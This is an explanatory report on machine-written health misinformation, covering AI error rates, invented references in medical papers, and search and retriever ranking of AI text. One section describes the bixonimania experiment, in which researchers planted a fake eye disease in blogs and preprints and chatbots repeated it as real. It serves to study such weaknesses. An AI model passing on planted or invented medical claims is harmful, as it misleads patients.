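In the newspaper audit *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, AI-generated articles were about eight times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented or incorrect claims. News may be an especially hard test, however, because a model has no record of what a council member said last night unless someone provides one, so it has more occasion to invent details than in an explanation of diabetes.

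The other study found no sign that the web is becoming less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues tested what they call the truth decay hypothesis, that false statements become more common as machine text spreads. They drew 33 monthly samples of web pages from between August 2022 and May 2025, and checked facts in two steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out up to five specific, verifiable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. It ignored opinions, predictions and vague statements.
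2. Fifty paid annotators searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Each annotator covered five articles, with some overlap so that the researchers could compare their verdicts.

The researchers then compared each month's share of refuted claims with its level of AI writing. The correlation was −0.19, so months with more machine text tended to have a slightly smaller share of refuted claims. The p-value was 0.27, which means if there were no link, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

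This is evidence against the idea that machine text has filled the web with easily refuted falsehoods, but the samples were small. Fifty people with five articles each can cover at most 250 pages, or about 200 after the overlap, which is roughly six pages and 30 claims a month. To use invented rates, suppose that 5% of claims on human pages and 10% on machine pages are false. As machine text grew from nothing to 35% of new pages, the overall share of false claims would rise from 5% to 6.75%. With only 30 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about four percentage points. The study could therefore easily have missed an error rate twice as high on machine pages as on human ones.

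The method also overlooks some of the errors that matter most in health. The model extracts only claims, so it can't detect a missing warning. If an article invents a patient's recovery or an obscure trial, an annotator who finds nothing about it should choose "not enough evidence", so the claim doesn't count as false. The annotators were not medical experts. The pages came from the general English-language web and there was no separate result for health, so a change confined to supplement sites would hardly show up.

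The newspaper audit compared machine and human articles directly, so it is much better suited to detecting a difference between them. Health articles probably contain more errors when nobody checks the draft, but neither study is enough to estimate how many more.

### How much misinformation machine text adds

When a machine-written article replaces a human-written one, it adds misinformation only if it is wrong more often than the article it replaced. The effect also grows with the number of readers:

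added exposure = times read × (machine error rate − human error rate)

Here the error rate is the share of articles with a serious error. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Publisher | Times read | Machine error rate | Human error rate | Added exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure supplement site | 20,000 | 40% | 10% | 6,000 |
| Popular health site | 5,000,000 | 6% | 5% | 50,000 |
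| Popular health site with a better model | 5,000,000 | 3% | 5% | −100,000 |

The supplement site is far less accurate, but the popular site exposes more people to additional errors because it has far more readers. In the last row, machine text reduces misinformation, which might happen if Smick and colleagues' results held for published pages.

About 12 of every 100 health articles in the newspaper audit involved AI. At the error rates found across all subjects, 41% for AI-generated articles and 5% for human-written ones, about nine of those 100 would be faulty, compared with five if people had written them all. This rough estimate assumes that health articles resemble the rest of the newspaper and that partly AI-written articles are as error-prone as fully AI-generated ones. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic.

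The formula counts all serious errors equally, although a wrong insulin dose can kill and a wrong claim about milk probably won't. It also subtracts the human error rate, which makes sense only if a human-written article would otherwise have existed. When nobody has written about a question, such as how an obscure herb interacts with a new drug, every error in the machine-written page is new, and so is every correct answer, which may be the only one a reader can find.

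## Machine text and invented sources in medical research

Few patients read medical journals, but much of what they do read relies on them. Journalists report new studies, health websites cite papers to support their advice, and AI search tools often give research more weight than ordinary web pages. Doctors also depend on journals through clinical guidelines, which draw on systematic reviews that pool the research on a question. A false claim in a paper can therefore reach many people who never see the paper.

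### How many medical papers involve AI

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran Originality.AI's detector on 7,251 articles that the American journal *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. They flagged an article if the detector rated it more likely than not that AI had generated over 10% of the text. The flagged share rose from 0% in the first month to 11.3% in the last. Before AI writing tools became popular, the monthly share never exceeded 2.2%, so false flags explain little of the rise. Over the whole period, the detector flagged 6.7% of invited commentaries and 2.2% of original research articles.

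Word counts give much higher figures. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied almost 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles run by the US government. They used 379 words that had become suspiciously common since ChatGPT's release, such as "delves", "potential" and "these". From the trend in 2018–2022, they projected how many papers would contain each word if nobody used AI, then compared the projection with the actual number:

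share of papers involving AI ≥ (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so AI had affected at least 25% of those (17/67). A single word gives only a minimum, because many AI-edited abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a large set. Nearly every AI-edited paper should contain one, which brings the minimum close to the true share.

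| Period | Abstracts | Full papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 9% | 19% |
| 2024 | 31% | 52% |
| 2025 | 53% | 77% |
| December 2025 | 68% | 89% |

Large sets of words also make the estimate fragile, because most human-written papers contain at least one of the words. In the set that the researchers used to compare countries, the share of papers containing a listed word rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, which gave an estimate of 68% for 2025. If people had started using these words more often, so that 90% of papers would have contained one without AI, the estimate would drop to 50%. Some people pick up the models' vocabulary and others deliberately avoid it, and Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger. Their figures are consistent with a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance.

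The gap between 11.3% and 89% is smaller than it looks. The second figure is nine months newer and includes papers in which a model edited a single paragraph, while Wolfrath and colleagues looked for papers with more than 10% AI-generated text. Their detector probably also missed some of those. The share varies by country too. Holzwarth and colleagues' 2025 estimates range from 28% for papers from the United Kingdom to 85% for South Korea, with the United States at 39% and China at 82%. Most new biomedical papers probably involve some AI writing or editing, but nobody has a good estimate of how many were written mostly by a model.

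Older detectors can't establish how common AI-written text is in medical papers. Schneider, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Text in Neurosurgical Publications*, split 100 neurosurgery papers into 2,452 passages. The software flagged 41 passages, spread across 20 papers. They estimate that it wrongly flags 1% of human text, which would produce about 25 flags even if people had written everything.

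### What authors disclose

Readers of these papers rarely learn about the AI use. Only 15 of the 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* included a disclosure that a language model had helped with the writing. The detector flagged 195 articles, and only six of them (3.1%) had a disclosure. The other nine articles with disclosures may have involved only light AI editing, or the detector may have missed them.

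He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found even less disclosure across the sciences. About 70% of the 5,114 leading journals they examined had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required authors to disclose AI use. Yet AI writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate was rising, but in early 2025 about 40 papers still showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

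That ratio may be too high. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but some journals ask for them in a cover letter or through the submission system. Disclosure was more common at the American Association for Cancer Research, which requires it when authors submit a manuscript. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* news story reporting that Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to the association's journals in 2024, and that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed using AI.

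Some of this silence is probably innocent, since authors may not know how much help they have to report. He and Bu suggest that others fear reviewers will doubt their work. The cancer association told the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, that its journals were much more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI-generated text. But weaker manuscripts may involve AI more often, so this doesn't show that editors were punishing its use.

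### Language editing and invented content

Much of the AI use in medical papers is probably language editing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries involved AI, compared with 72% from the rest of the world. They cite a 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, in which 28% had used AI to edit a paper but only 8% to write a first draft. Among passages of equal length, they found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. Discussions contain more argument and free prose, which are hard to write in a second language.

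Editing of this kind can help patients as well as authors. If a surgeon in Seoul has run a sound trial, a model can make the paper clear enough for foreign doctors to use without changing the results. Invented data or references give readers false evidence. Detectors and word counts cannot separate the two uses, because a model may polish true and false results in the same style. Fabricated data can also go unnoticed when no AI is involved, since a person can write up imaginary patients by hand and cite only real papers.

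Invented references are easier to study than machine text because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Asking a model only to improve a paper's English seems unlikely to produce them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a 2026 audit of ten language models, found no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that hadn't asked for any.

All the invented references that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found came from prompts that requested sources. When at least three models had independently produced the same reference, it was accurate 95.6% of the time. An author who asks one model for supporting studies and pastes in the answer doesn't get this check.

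### References to papers that don't exist

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for invented references in 2.5 million PubMed Central articles published between January 2023 and February 2026. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works, reports that the team found 4,046, spread over 2,810 articles. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the trend:

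| Publication date | Articles with at least one invented reference |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

A second audit points to a far larger problem. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 19.2 million references from a random tenth of recent PubMed Central papers, along with references from three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They looked up each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over the pre-ChatGPT failure rate. By August 2025 that increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, or about 8,140 invented references that month.

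That is twice as many in one month as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. The methods explain at least part of the difference. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, the number the database assigns to each article it lists. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so this rule probably excluded most fake references. They also checked how many of the references they flagged were truly fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they had missed. Zhao and colleagues' method covers more references but can't show which particular ones are fake, and it would also count references that had become harder to trace since 2022 for any other reason. The true number is probably well above 4,046. Both audits found that the sharpest rise started in mid-2024.

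Most of the affected papers seem to contain only a few bad references. In Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample, the share of papers with up to 10% untraceable references rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with 50% or more rose by only 0.02 points. This looks more like authors failing to check a model's suggestions than wholesale fraud. But in one extreme case, an article that Topaz and colleagues examined, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

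Neither audit can prove that AI invented a given reference. Topaz and colleagues say their data can't establish the cause, and name *paper mills* (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes besides careless AI use. Zhao and colleagues have stronger indirect evidence, because papers on the preprint server arXiv with more signs of AI writing also had more untraceable references. But arXiv mostly covers physics, mathematics and computing, so the pattern in medicine could differ.

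Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The highest-impact journals had fewer than others, but across the broad middle range, impact made little difference. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the articles that Topaz and colleagues identified. Some of the fake references had already spread to other articles, including systematic reviews that inform patient care.

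Readers who check a reference may also be misled. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication. Someone who searches for an invented paper may find its title listed and assume that it exists.

Google Scholar also lists whole papers that a chatbot appears to have written. In 2024, Jutta Haider of the University of Borås in Sweden and colleagues searched it for phrases typical of ChatGPT's replies, such as a mention of its last "knowledge update". They identified 139 papers that seemed to involve undisclosed AI use, with health among the common subjects. Such a phrase is good evidence that a chatbot wrote part of a paper, but it doesn't show that the data are false. The search also misses papers whose authors deleted these phrases.

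### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

Invented references can have more influence in a government report than in an obscure journal. The "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 presented the US administration's view of why American children are unhealthy, including its concerns about diet, chemicals and medication. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the papers cited in the report did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, said she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report attributed to her.

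The *Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software inserts when it cites a source. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the faulty references.

The marker is strong evidence that someone used an OpenAI tool to collect at least some of the references. It doesn't show that a model wrote the report's text, or that every reference to a nonexistent paper came from that tool. Zhao and colleagues cite the case as an example of AI hallucination in government. Hallucination is the most likely explanation, but the government has not published an account of how the references got into the report.

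### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, worked with her team to invent an eye condition called bixonimania, and AI tools spread the false claim. She gives her account in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Many of her students didn't understand where language models get their information, and she wanted an example they could follow from the first mention of a disease to a chatbot's answer.

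The supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discolored eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. The team began with blog posts on Medium in March 2024, then posted two fake studies on a preprint server on April 26 and May 6. They planted warning signs that anyone who read the papers should have noticed:

- The name ends in "-mania", which doctors use for psychiatric conditions.
- The lead author, "Lazljiv Izgubljenovic", has a name that roughly means "lying loser" and works at a university that doesn't exist.
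- The text says "this entire paper is made up" and describes the participants as made up too.
- The acknowledgments thank colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers came after users had asked about bixonimania by name, which makes a model more likely to repeat a false idea. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. She reported individual conversations, so we don't know how often an ordinary patient would have received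 the false diagnosis.

Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, dates the earliest answer, from Copilot, to April 13, almost two weeks before the first preprint appeared. If that date is right, Copilot relied on the blog posts rather than the preprints. It probably found them through a live web search, since a month is very little time to train and release a new model. This fits Osmanovic Thunström's surprise that the chatbots had picked up even the blogs.

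The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. In their discussion of screen time, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the fake preprints. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she did not test this separately.

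The journal *Cureus* withdrew the article 16 months later. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), says the article had three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and that the editors no longer trusted the work's accuracy or origin. The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice doesn't mention AI, so we don't know whether a chatbot supplied the reference to the fictitious disease or the authors found it themselves and didn't read the preprint closely.

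The preprint server has since removed both fake studies. Kumar reports that many chatbots began to describe bixonimania as fictional soon after *Nature* published an article about the experiment on April 7, 2026.

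## How search engines rank machine-written pages

Before anyone types a query, a search engine copies pages from the web and stores them in an index, unless a publisher has asked it to leave a page out, as *Men's Journal* did with its testosterone article. When a query arrives, a fast program called a *retriever* picks candidate pages from the index, and a slower *re-ranker* puts them in order. Commercial search engines also use links, spam checks and other signals, and they keep most of the details secret.

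The older retrievers compare words. BM25, the best-known, gives a page a higher score the more often the query's words appear in it, and rare words count for more. Newer *neural retrievers* use a language model to turn the query and each page into long lists of numbers, then multiply the lists number by number and add up the results:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ

Training gives texts with related meanings similar lists. A search for "hypertension" can therefore find a page that only mentions "high blood pressure".

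A search engine can rank a page without knowing who wrote it, but authorship can still affect the ranking. The search company may remove or demote certain kinds of machine text under its spam rules. Machine text may also appear on sites that rank lower for other reasons, such as having few links. A neural retriever may also score machine text differently because of its style.

### Google's rules on AI content

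Google (2023) said in a policy blog post that it rewards high-quality content whether a person or a machine produced it, but treats using AI to manipulate rankings as spam. Its current guidance still describes generative AI as useful for researching a topic and structuring original content.

The Google rule that matters most for content farms bans *scaled content abuse*, which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies "no matter how it's created", so a company that paid people to write the same pages would also break it. Google's examples include using AI to produce many pages without adding value, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. The 18 keyword sites that He and Govindan traced to one owner seem to fit this description. Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers,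 and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

This rule depends on a publisher's purpose and the value of the pages, so it covers only some of the health text that could mislead readers. It doesn't apply to a clinic that posts one careless machine-written article about insulin, because a single article isn't content at scale. A hospital that publishes hundreds of carefully checked machine-written leaflets does produce content at scale, but it is also exempt because it isn't abusing the system.

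Two of Google's other spam rules affect health pages. One forbids buying an expired web address and filling it with low-value content to exploit its old ranking. Google's example is a medical charity's former site that now sells commercial medical products. The other covers third-party content published on a site mainly because the site already ranks well. Google says it would probably act if a well-known business publication copied an unsigned article from a marketplace for CBD oils (cannabis extracts) and the article linked to that marketplace. For legal reasons, Google handles such cases differently in the European Economic Area, where the page would have to rank on its own merits.

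Google also generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. This probably helps machine-written articles in established newspapers, which readers already trust and search engines already rate highly.

On October 1, 2026, Google updated its guidance to warn that language models predict likely words rather than retrieve facts. It now tells publishers it is "critical" to check all AI-generated content by hand before publishing. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines*, reports that Google made the change to match what it already tells developers at its events. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*, Google announced no change to its rankings. The new wording is therefore advice, and a publisher who ignores it won't necessarily rank lower.

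Google is even less strict about AI labels, only suggesting in its guidance that publishers consider telling readers how they used automation. An unlabeled machine-written health article can comply with all of these rules.

### Health topics and human raters

Google has a stricter standard for topics where bad information can do serious harm, including health, safety, financial security and government. It calls these topics "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL). The standard appears in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), a manual for the people who rate its search results. The current edition is dated September 11, 2025.

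*Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's raters score search results. Google said in 2023 that there were about 16,000 raters, all employed by outside contractors. A rater sees a query and its results, and gives each page one score for how well it meets the searcher's need and another for its quality. The quality score depends on the page's main content, the reputation of the site and its authors, and their experience, expertise, authority and trustworthiness. YMYL ("Your Money or Your Life") pages get "the most scrutiny" on quality. Since March 2024, the guidelines have also listed significant factual errors as a sign of an untrustworthy page.

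Search Engine Journal quotes the rule, which reserves the "Lowest" rating for pages whose main content is almost entirely copied or AI-generated with little effort, originality or added value. A page doesn't get this rating for AI use alone.

Google uses raters' scores to compare versions of its search engine, not to decide where individual pages rank. For example, engineers might test a change that demotes supplement blogs with few links. Raters would compare the results with and without the change, and if they scored the new results higher, Google might adopt it. That would change the ranking of thousands of pages, including many that no rater had seen. Google ran 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023.

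Google combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. To show how large a point is, Pandu Nayak, then the company's vice president of search, told a court that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point.

Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* says the ratings don't directly affect how a page appears. No single rating does, but court records show that Google's ranking systems learn from some of the pooled ratings. The guidelines may therefore influence rankings more than Google's wording suggests. Publishers still can't use them as a recipe, as John Mueller of Google pointed out in May 2026 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2026).

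Raters who follow strict guidelines can still miss false health claims. Google asks raters to represent ordinary people in their region, and an ordinary person would probably have missed most of the 18 errors that a specialist found in the testosterone article. A rater can more easily see that a page has no named author, or that its author has no reputation elsewhere.

### Machine-dominated sites in Bing's results

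He and Govindan tested how often machine-dominated sites appear in search results. Between February and August 2025, they searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random articles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and collected the top 20 results for each, which came from 59,046 sites. Their system, DeGenTWeb, could classify only the 18,169 sites that had 15 suitable pages, and it classified 2,470 of them (13.6%) as machine-dominated.

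At least one machine-dominated site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the queries and in the top 20 for 63.5%. These sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11 and an average rank of 11.7 compared with 11.2. They also appeared about as often, averaging 6.1 results per site compared with 6.0. He and Govindan conclude that Bing does not seem to push such sites down much.

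That conclusion holds only for sites that reached the top 20. If Bing had removed a content farm or demoted it to rank 80, the site would not be in the data. The prevalence figures are lower bounds, because DeGenTWeb did not classify more than two thirds of the sites and misses some machine-written text on the rest.

### Machine-written articles in Google's results

Graphite, the marketing agency that estimated how many new articles are machine-written, also studied Google results in *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* In June 2025, its researchers collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms. They kept only English articles and list-style posts, then ran an AI detector made by the company Surfer on 500-word pieces of each. They counted an article as AI-generated if the detector flagged more than half of its text. By this measure, AI had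 generated 14% of the articles.

The AI-generated share was lower near the top, at 7% of first-place articles. Graphite reports that the detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of AI-generated ones. Correcting for these errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula makes the contrast larger, with a share of about 10% overall and 3% in first place.

Graphite also compared articles that appeared for the same search term, picking one AI-generated and one human-written article at random for each term that had both. The human-written articles tended to rank higher, and a difference this consistent would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Graphite doesn't report how many places separated the articles, so the difference could be small.

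This is a better test than the one in Graphite's earlier study, *AI Content & Search*, which compared the highest-ranking page of each kind. Half of the time, the best human-written page was in the top five and the best AI-generated page was on the second page of results. But fully AI-generated pages made up only about 3% of that sample, so many searches probably had just one, and a single page placed at random among 20 results would land on the second page half of the time. Human-written pages were far more numerous, so at least one was likely to rank near the top even if Google's ranking had nothing to do with authorship.

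The agency concludes that AI-generated content "does not perform well" in search. Its strongest argument is that AI generates about half of new articles but only 14% of the articles in Google's results. But many articles in the results may be older than ChatGPT. If only 28% of the results were newer, and AI had generated half of those, its share would be 14% without any penalty. Older articles have also had more time to collect links, and Visokay and colleagues found that machine text is most common on sites with few links. Google could therefore rank machine text lower without trying to detect it.

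### Comparing the two studies

The two studies' findings can both be true because they measure different things. The Bing study found that 43.8% of queries had at least one top-ten result from a machine-dominated site, while the other study found that people wrote 86% of articles. Most results can be human-written even if about half of searches turn up some machine text. For example, if a results page has five articles, each with a 14% chance of being AI-generated, the chance that at least one of them is AI-generated is 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%.

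In the Bing data, the 2,470 machine-dominated sites averaged 6.1 results each, or roughly 15,000 of the 200,000 results (7.5%). This is lower than Graphite's 14%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Bing study classified whole sites and left many unclassified, while Graphite classified individual articles.

The findings on rank also differ less than they seem to, since machine text ranked lower in both Google and Bing, though only slightly in Bing. Google may demote such pages more, or its results may differ because Graphite used other search terms. The terms could matter because a common one brings up pages from many established sites, while an unusual how-to question may have few good answers.

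Neither study gives separate results for health. Some of the wikiHow titles probably concerned health, but He and Govindan don't report them as a group. Health was not among the ten categories in Graphite's 2024 study or the seven named in its 2025 results. Among those seven, articles that the detector rated more than 90% AI made up 4.5% of results about food and 14.1% of those about productivity, so the overall average is a poor guide to any one subject.

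Google's stricter standard for health could keep the share of machine-written pages low in results for common searches such as "type 2 diabetes symptoms", for which hospitals and government agencies have good pages. Machine-written pages could be more common in results for an obscure herb, which may have no official page to rank first. There is some evidence that Google applies this standard in practice. In August 2018, a few weeks after it rewrote its rater guidelines to put more weight on expertise and trust, a ranking update sharply changed the positions of health sites.

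The results may also have changed since 2025. *Google Changed Its Helpful Content Guidelines To Emphasize Good 'Main Content'* (Haynes, 2026) describes a revision of Google's advice to publishers, and *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out* (Southern, 2026) reports a worldwide update to the rankings. Both changes came more than a year after the researchers collected their data.

Rankings also don't measure how many people read machine-written text. The researchers weighted every query equally, although people type some far more often than others. They recorded where pages appeared but not whether anyone clicked on them, and someone who clicks may leave after one sentence or not believe the page. To estimate readership, researchers would need data that search companies have on how often people search for each term and how many click on each result. Belief has to be studied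 separately, with surveys and experiments.

### Neural retrievers and machine text

Unlike studies of live search engines, laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of wording. In the first such experiment, reported in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 rewrite each of 5,183 research abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without changing its meaning. They then ran test queries on a collection containing both the originals and the rewrites. In a check of 50 pairs from each source, people judged the two versions equally relevant in 98–100% of cases and usually equal in quality.

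If wording made no difference, each version should come first about equally often. For the research abstracts, the results were:

| System | Type | Relevant original came first | Relevant rewrite came first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF | Keyword | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| BM25 | Keyword | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE | Neural retriever | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B | Neural retriever | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever | Neural retriever | 24.0% | 31.0% |
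| BM25, then monoT5 | Keyword retriever, neural re-ranker | 19.7% | 39.7% |

The neural systems ranked the rewrites higher than the originals, and the effect was largest for the re-ranker monoT5. BM25 put the original first more often, but when monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results, the rewrite came first twice as often as the original. With ChatGPT's rewrites, however, BM25 put each version first for 24.3% of queries. After monoT5's reordering, the rewrite came first for 39.3% and the original for 21.3%. For the remaining queries, an irrelevant text came first.

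Keyword systems seem to favor human text only because people wrote the queries. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that keyword retrievers ranked human texts higher for human queries but machine texts higher for queries rephrased by GPT-4. These systems rank texts by how well their words match the query, regardless of who wrote them. This could matter more as AI search tools write more of the queries.

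### Why neural retrievers rank machine text higher

Dai and colleagues proposed that machine text is easier for neural retrievers to process. They found that the rewrites had more focused meanings and lower perplexity (more predictable wording). Because neural retrievers are built from language models, they might wrongly score predictable wording as more relevant. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation further.

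More recent experiments suggest that retrievers favor machine-written text mainly because of how developers train them. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries with passages people marked as relevant. Before this training, Contriever ranked the original research abstract first for 27.7% of queries and the machine rewrite first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers had no consistent preference before the training, but all those tested ranked machine text higher after it. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the retrievers' own networks and found that it predicted relevance hardly better than chance.

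*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on relevance labels could make retrievers favor machine text. The passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to have more predictable wording and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest. Machine text differs from human text in the same ways, so a retriever that learns to recognize the style of relevant passages will also give machine text higher scores. Predictability is only part of that style, however, because it correlated very weakly with the retrievers' scores (between −0.02 and −0.03).

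Researchers tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine text on every collection, although nine of those 70 differences could be due to chance. The other eight had mixed results. Machine rewrites are often shorter than the originals, but making them longer did not reverse the preference.

Two of the collections, NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) and TREC-COVID (coronavirus research), concern health. The researchers measured each kind of text's share of the top five results, giving higher places more weight. An even split would give machine text 50%. For the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, it got 53–54% on NFCorpus and 57–67% on TREC-COVID. The preference therefore extends to medical text, though it is small on NFCorpus.

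These experiments used publicly available retrievers, which may be quite different from those Google and Bing use. The experiments also compared texts with the same meaning, whereas real pages differ in content, links and reputation. The field studies found no advantage for machine text, so if the preference exists in commercial search engines, other factors seem to outweigh it. The preference would probably matter most when those factors are nearly equal, for example when two little-known sites answer the same question about a supplement. A content farm could also benefit by having a model rewrite another small site's article, since the copy might then outrank the original.

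None of the experiments tested whether false text outranks true text, because the rewrites were meant to preserve the facts. A retriever that favors a certain style could still rank a fluent article higher even if it gave a wrong dose, since the error would barely change the style.

Developers can reduce search engines' preference for machine-written text. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages had more similar styles, and by removing the part of each page's numerical representation that reflects machine-written style. But reducing the preference may make rankings less accurate. In more than 1,000 experiments, *Cocktail* (2024) found that neural retrievers better at ranking relevant texts also tended to favor machine text more.

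## How AI search tools reuse machine-written pages

Few people look past the first page of ordinary search results, but AI search tools draw on a wider set of pages and combine them into one answer. A machine-written page can therefore influence people who never visit it.

Google's AI Overviews probably reach more people than any other AI search tool, and they appear far more often for questions than for short search terms. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found Overviews for 26.6% of 278 trending US health searches in spring 2026. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 full health questions in September and got Overviews for 96.4% of them. SE Ranking's *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* reports Overviews for over 82% of health searches in Germany.

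### From question to cited answer

Suppose a supplement shop publishes a machine-written article claiming that an obscure herb controls blood sugar as well as the diabetes drug metformin. The claim comes from a single experiment on mice, which comes up only near the end. Someone with diabetes then asks an AI search tool whether they can take the herb instead of their tablets. The tool typically works as follows, and the claim can become more misleading at each step:

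1. The tool turns the question into one or more searches. If it searches for "natural alternatives to metformin", it will mostly find pages that assume such alternatives exist.
2. It retrieves candidate pages from an index. Doctors rarely write about obscure herbs, so the shop's article may have little competition.
3. It selects a few pages or passages and passes them to a language model. If it selects the paragraph with the claim but not the one about mice, the model never receives the qualification.
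4. The model writes a summary. The shop's claim now appears in the same neutral prose as a hospital's description of metformin, without the "buy now" button that might have made the reader suspicious.
5. The tool attaches links. These make the claim look checked, especially if one of them leads to the hospital.

The sources cited in Google's overviews differ a lot from the ordinary search ranking, although Google describes them as "top web results". Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same search. In Agnoli and colleagues' test, the overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the ordinary top five, even though overviews with any citations had 8.5 on average.

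The two studies disagree about whether the overviews' sources are worse than ordinary search results. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer academic and government sites. The cited pages scored lower than the ordinary top five results on four of six credibility criteria, though the differences were small. Xu and colleagues rated the cited domains as more credible than the first-page results, including for health (0.74 compared with 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). But their scale comes from ratings of news sites, and they compared the overviews with the whole first page. Agnoli and colleagues' result is the better guide for health because they rated individual pages and compared them with Google's top five results, which are probably its most reliable for a health question.

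### Four AI search tools and their sources

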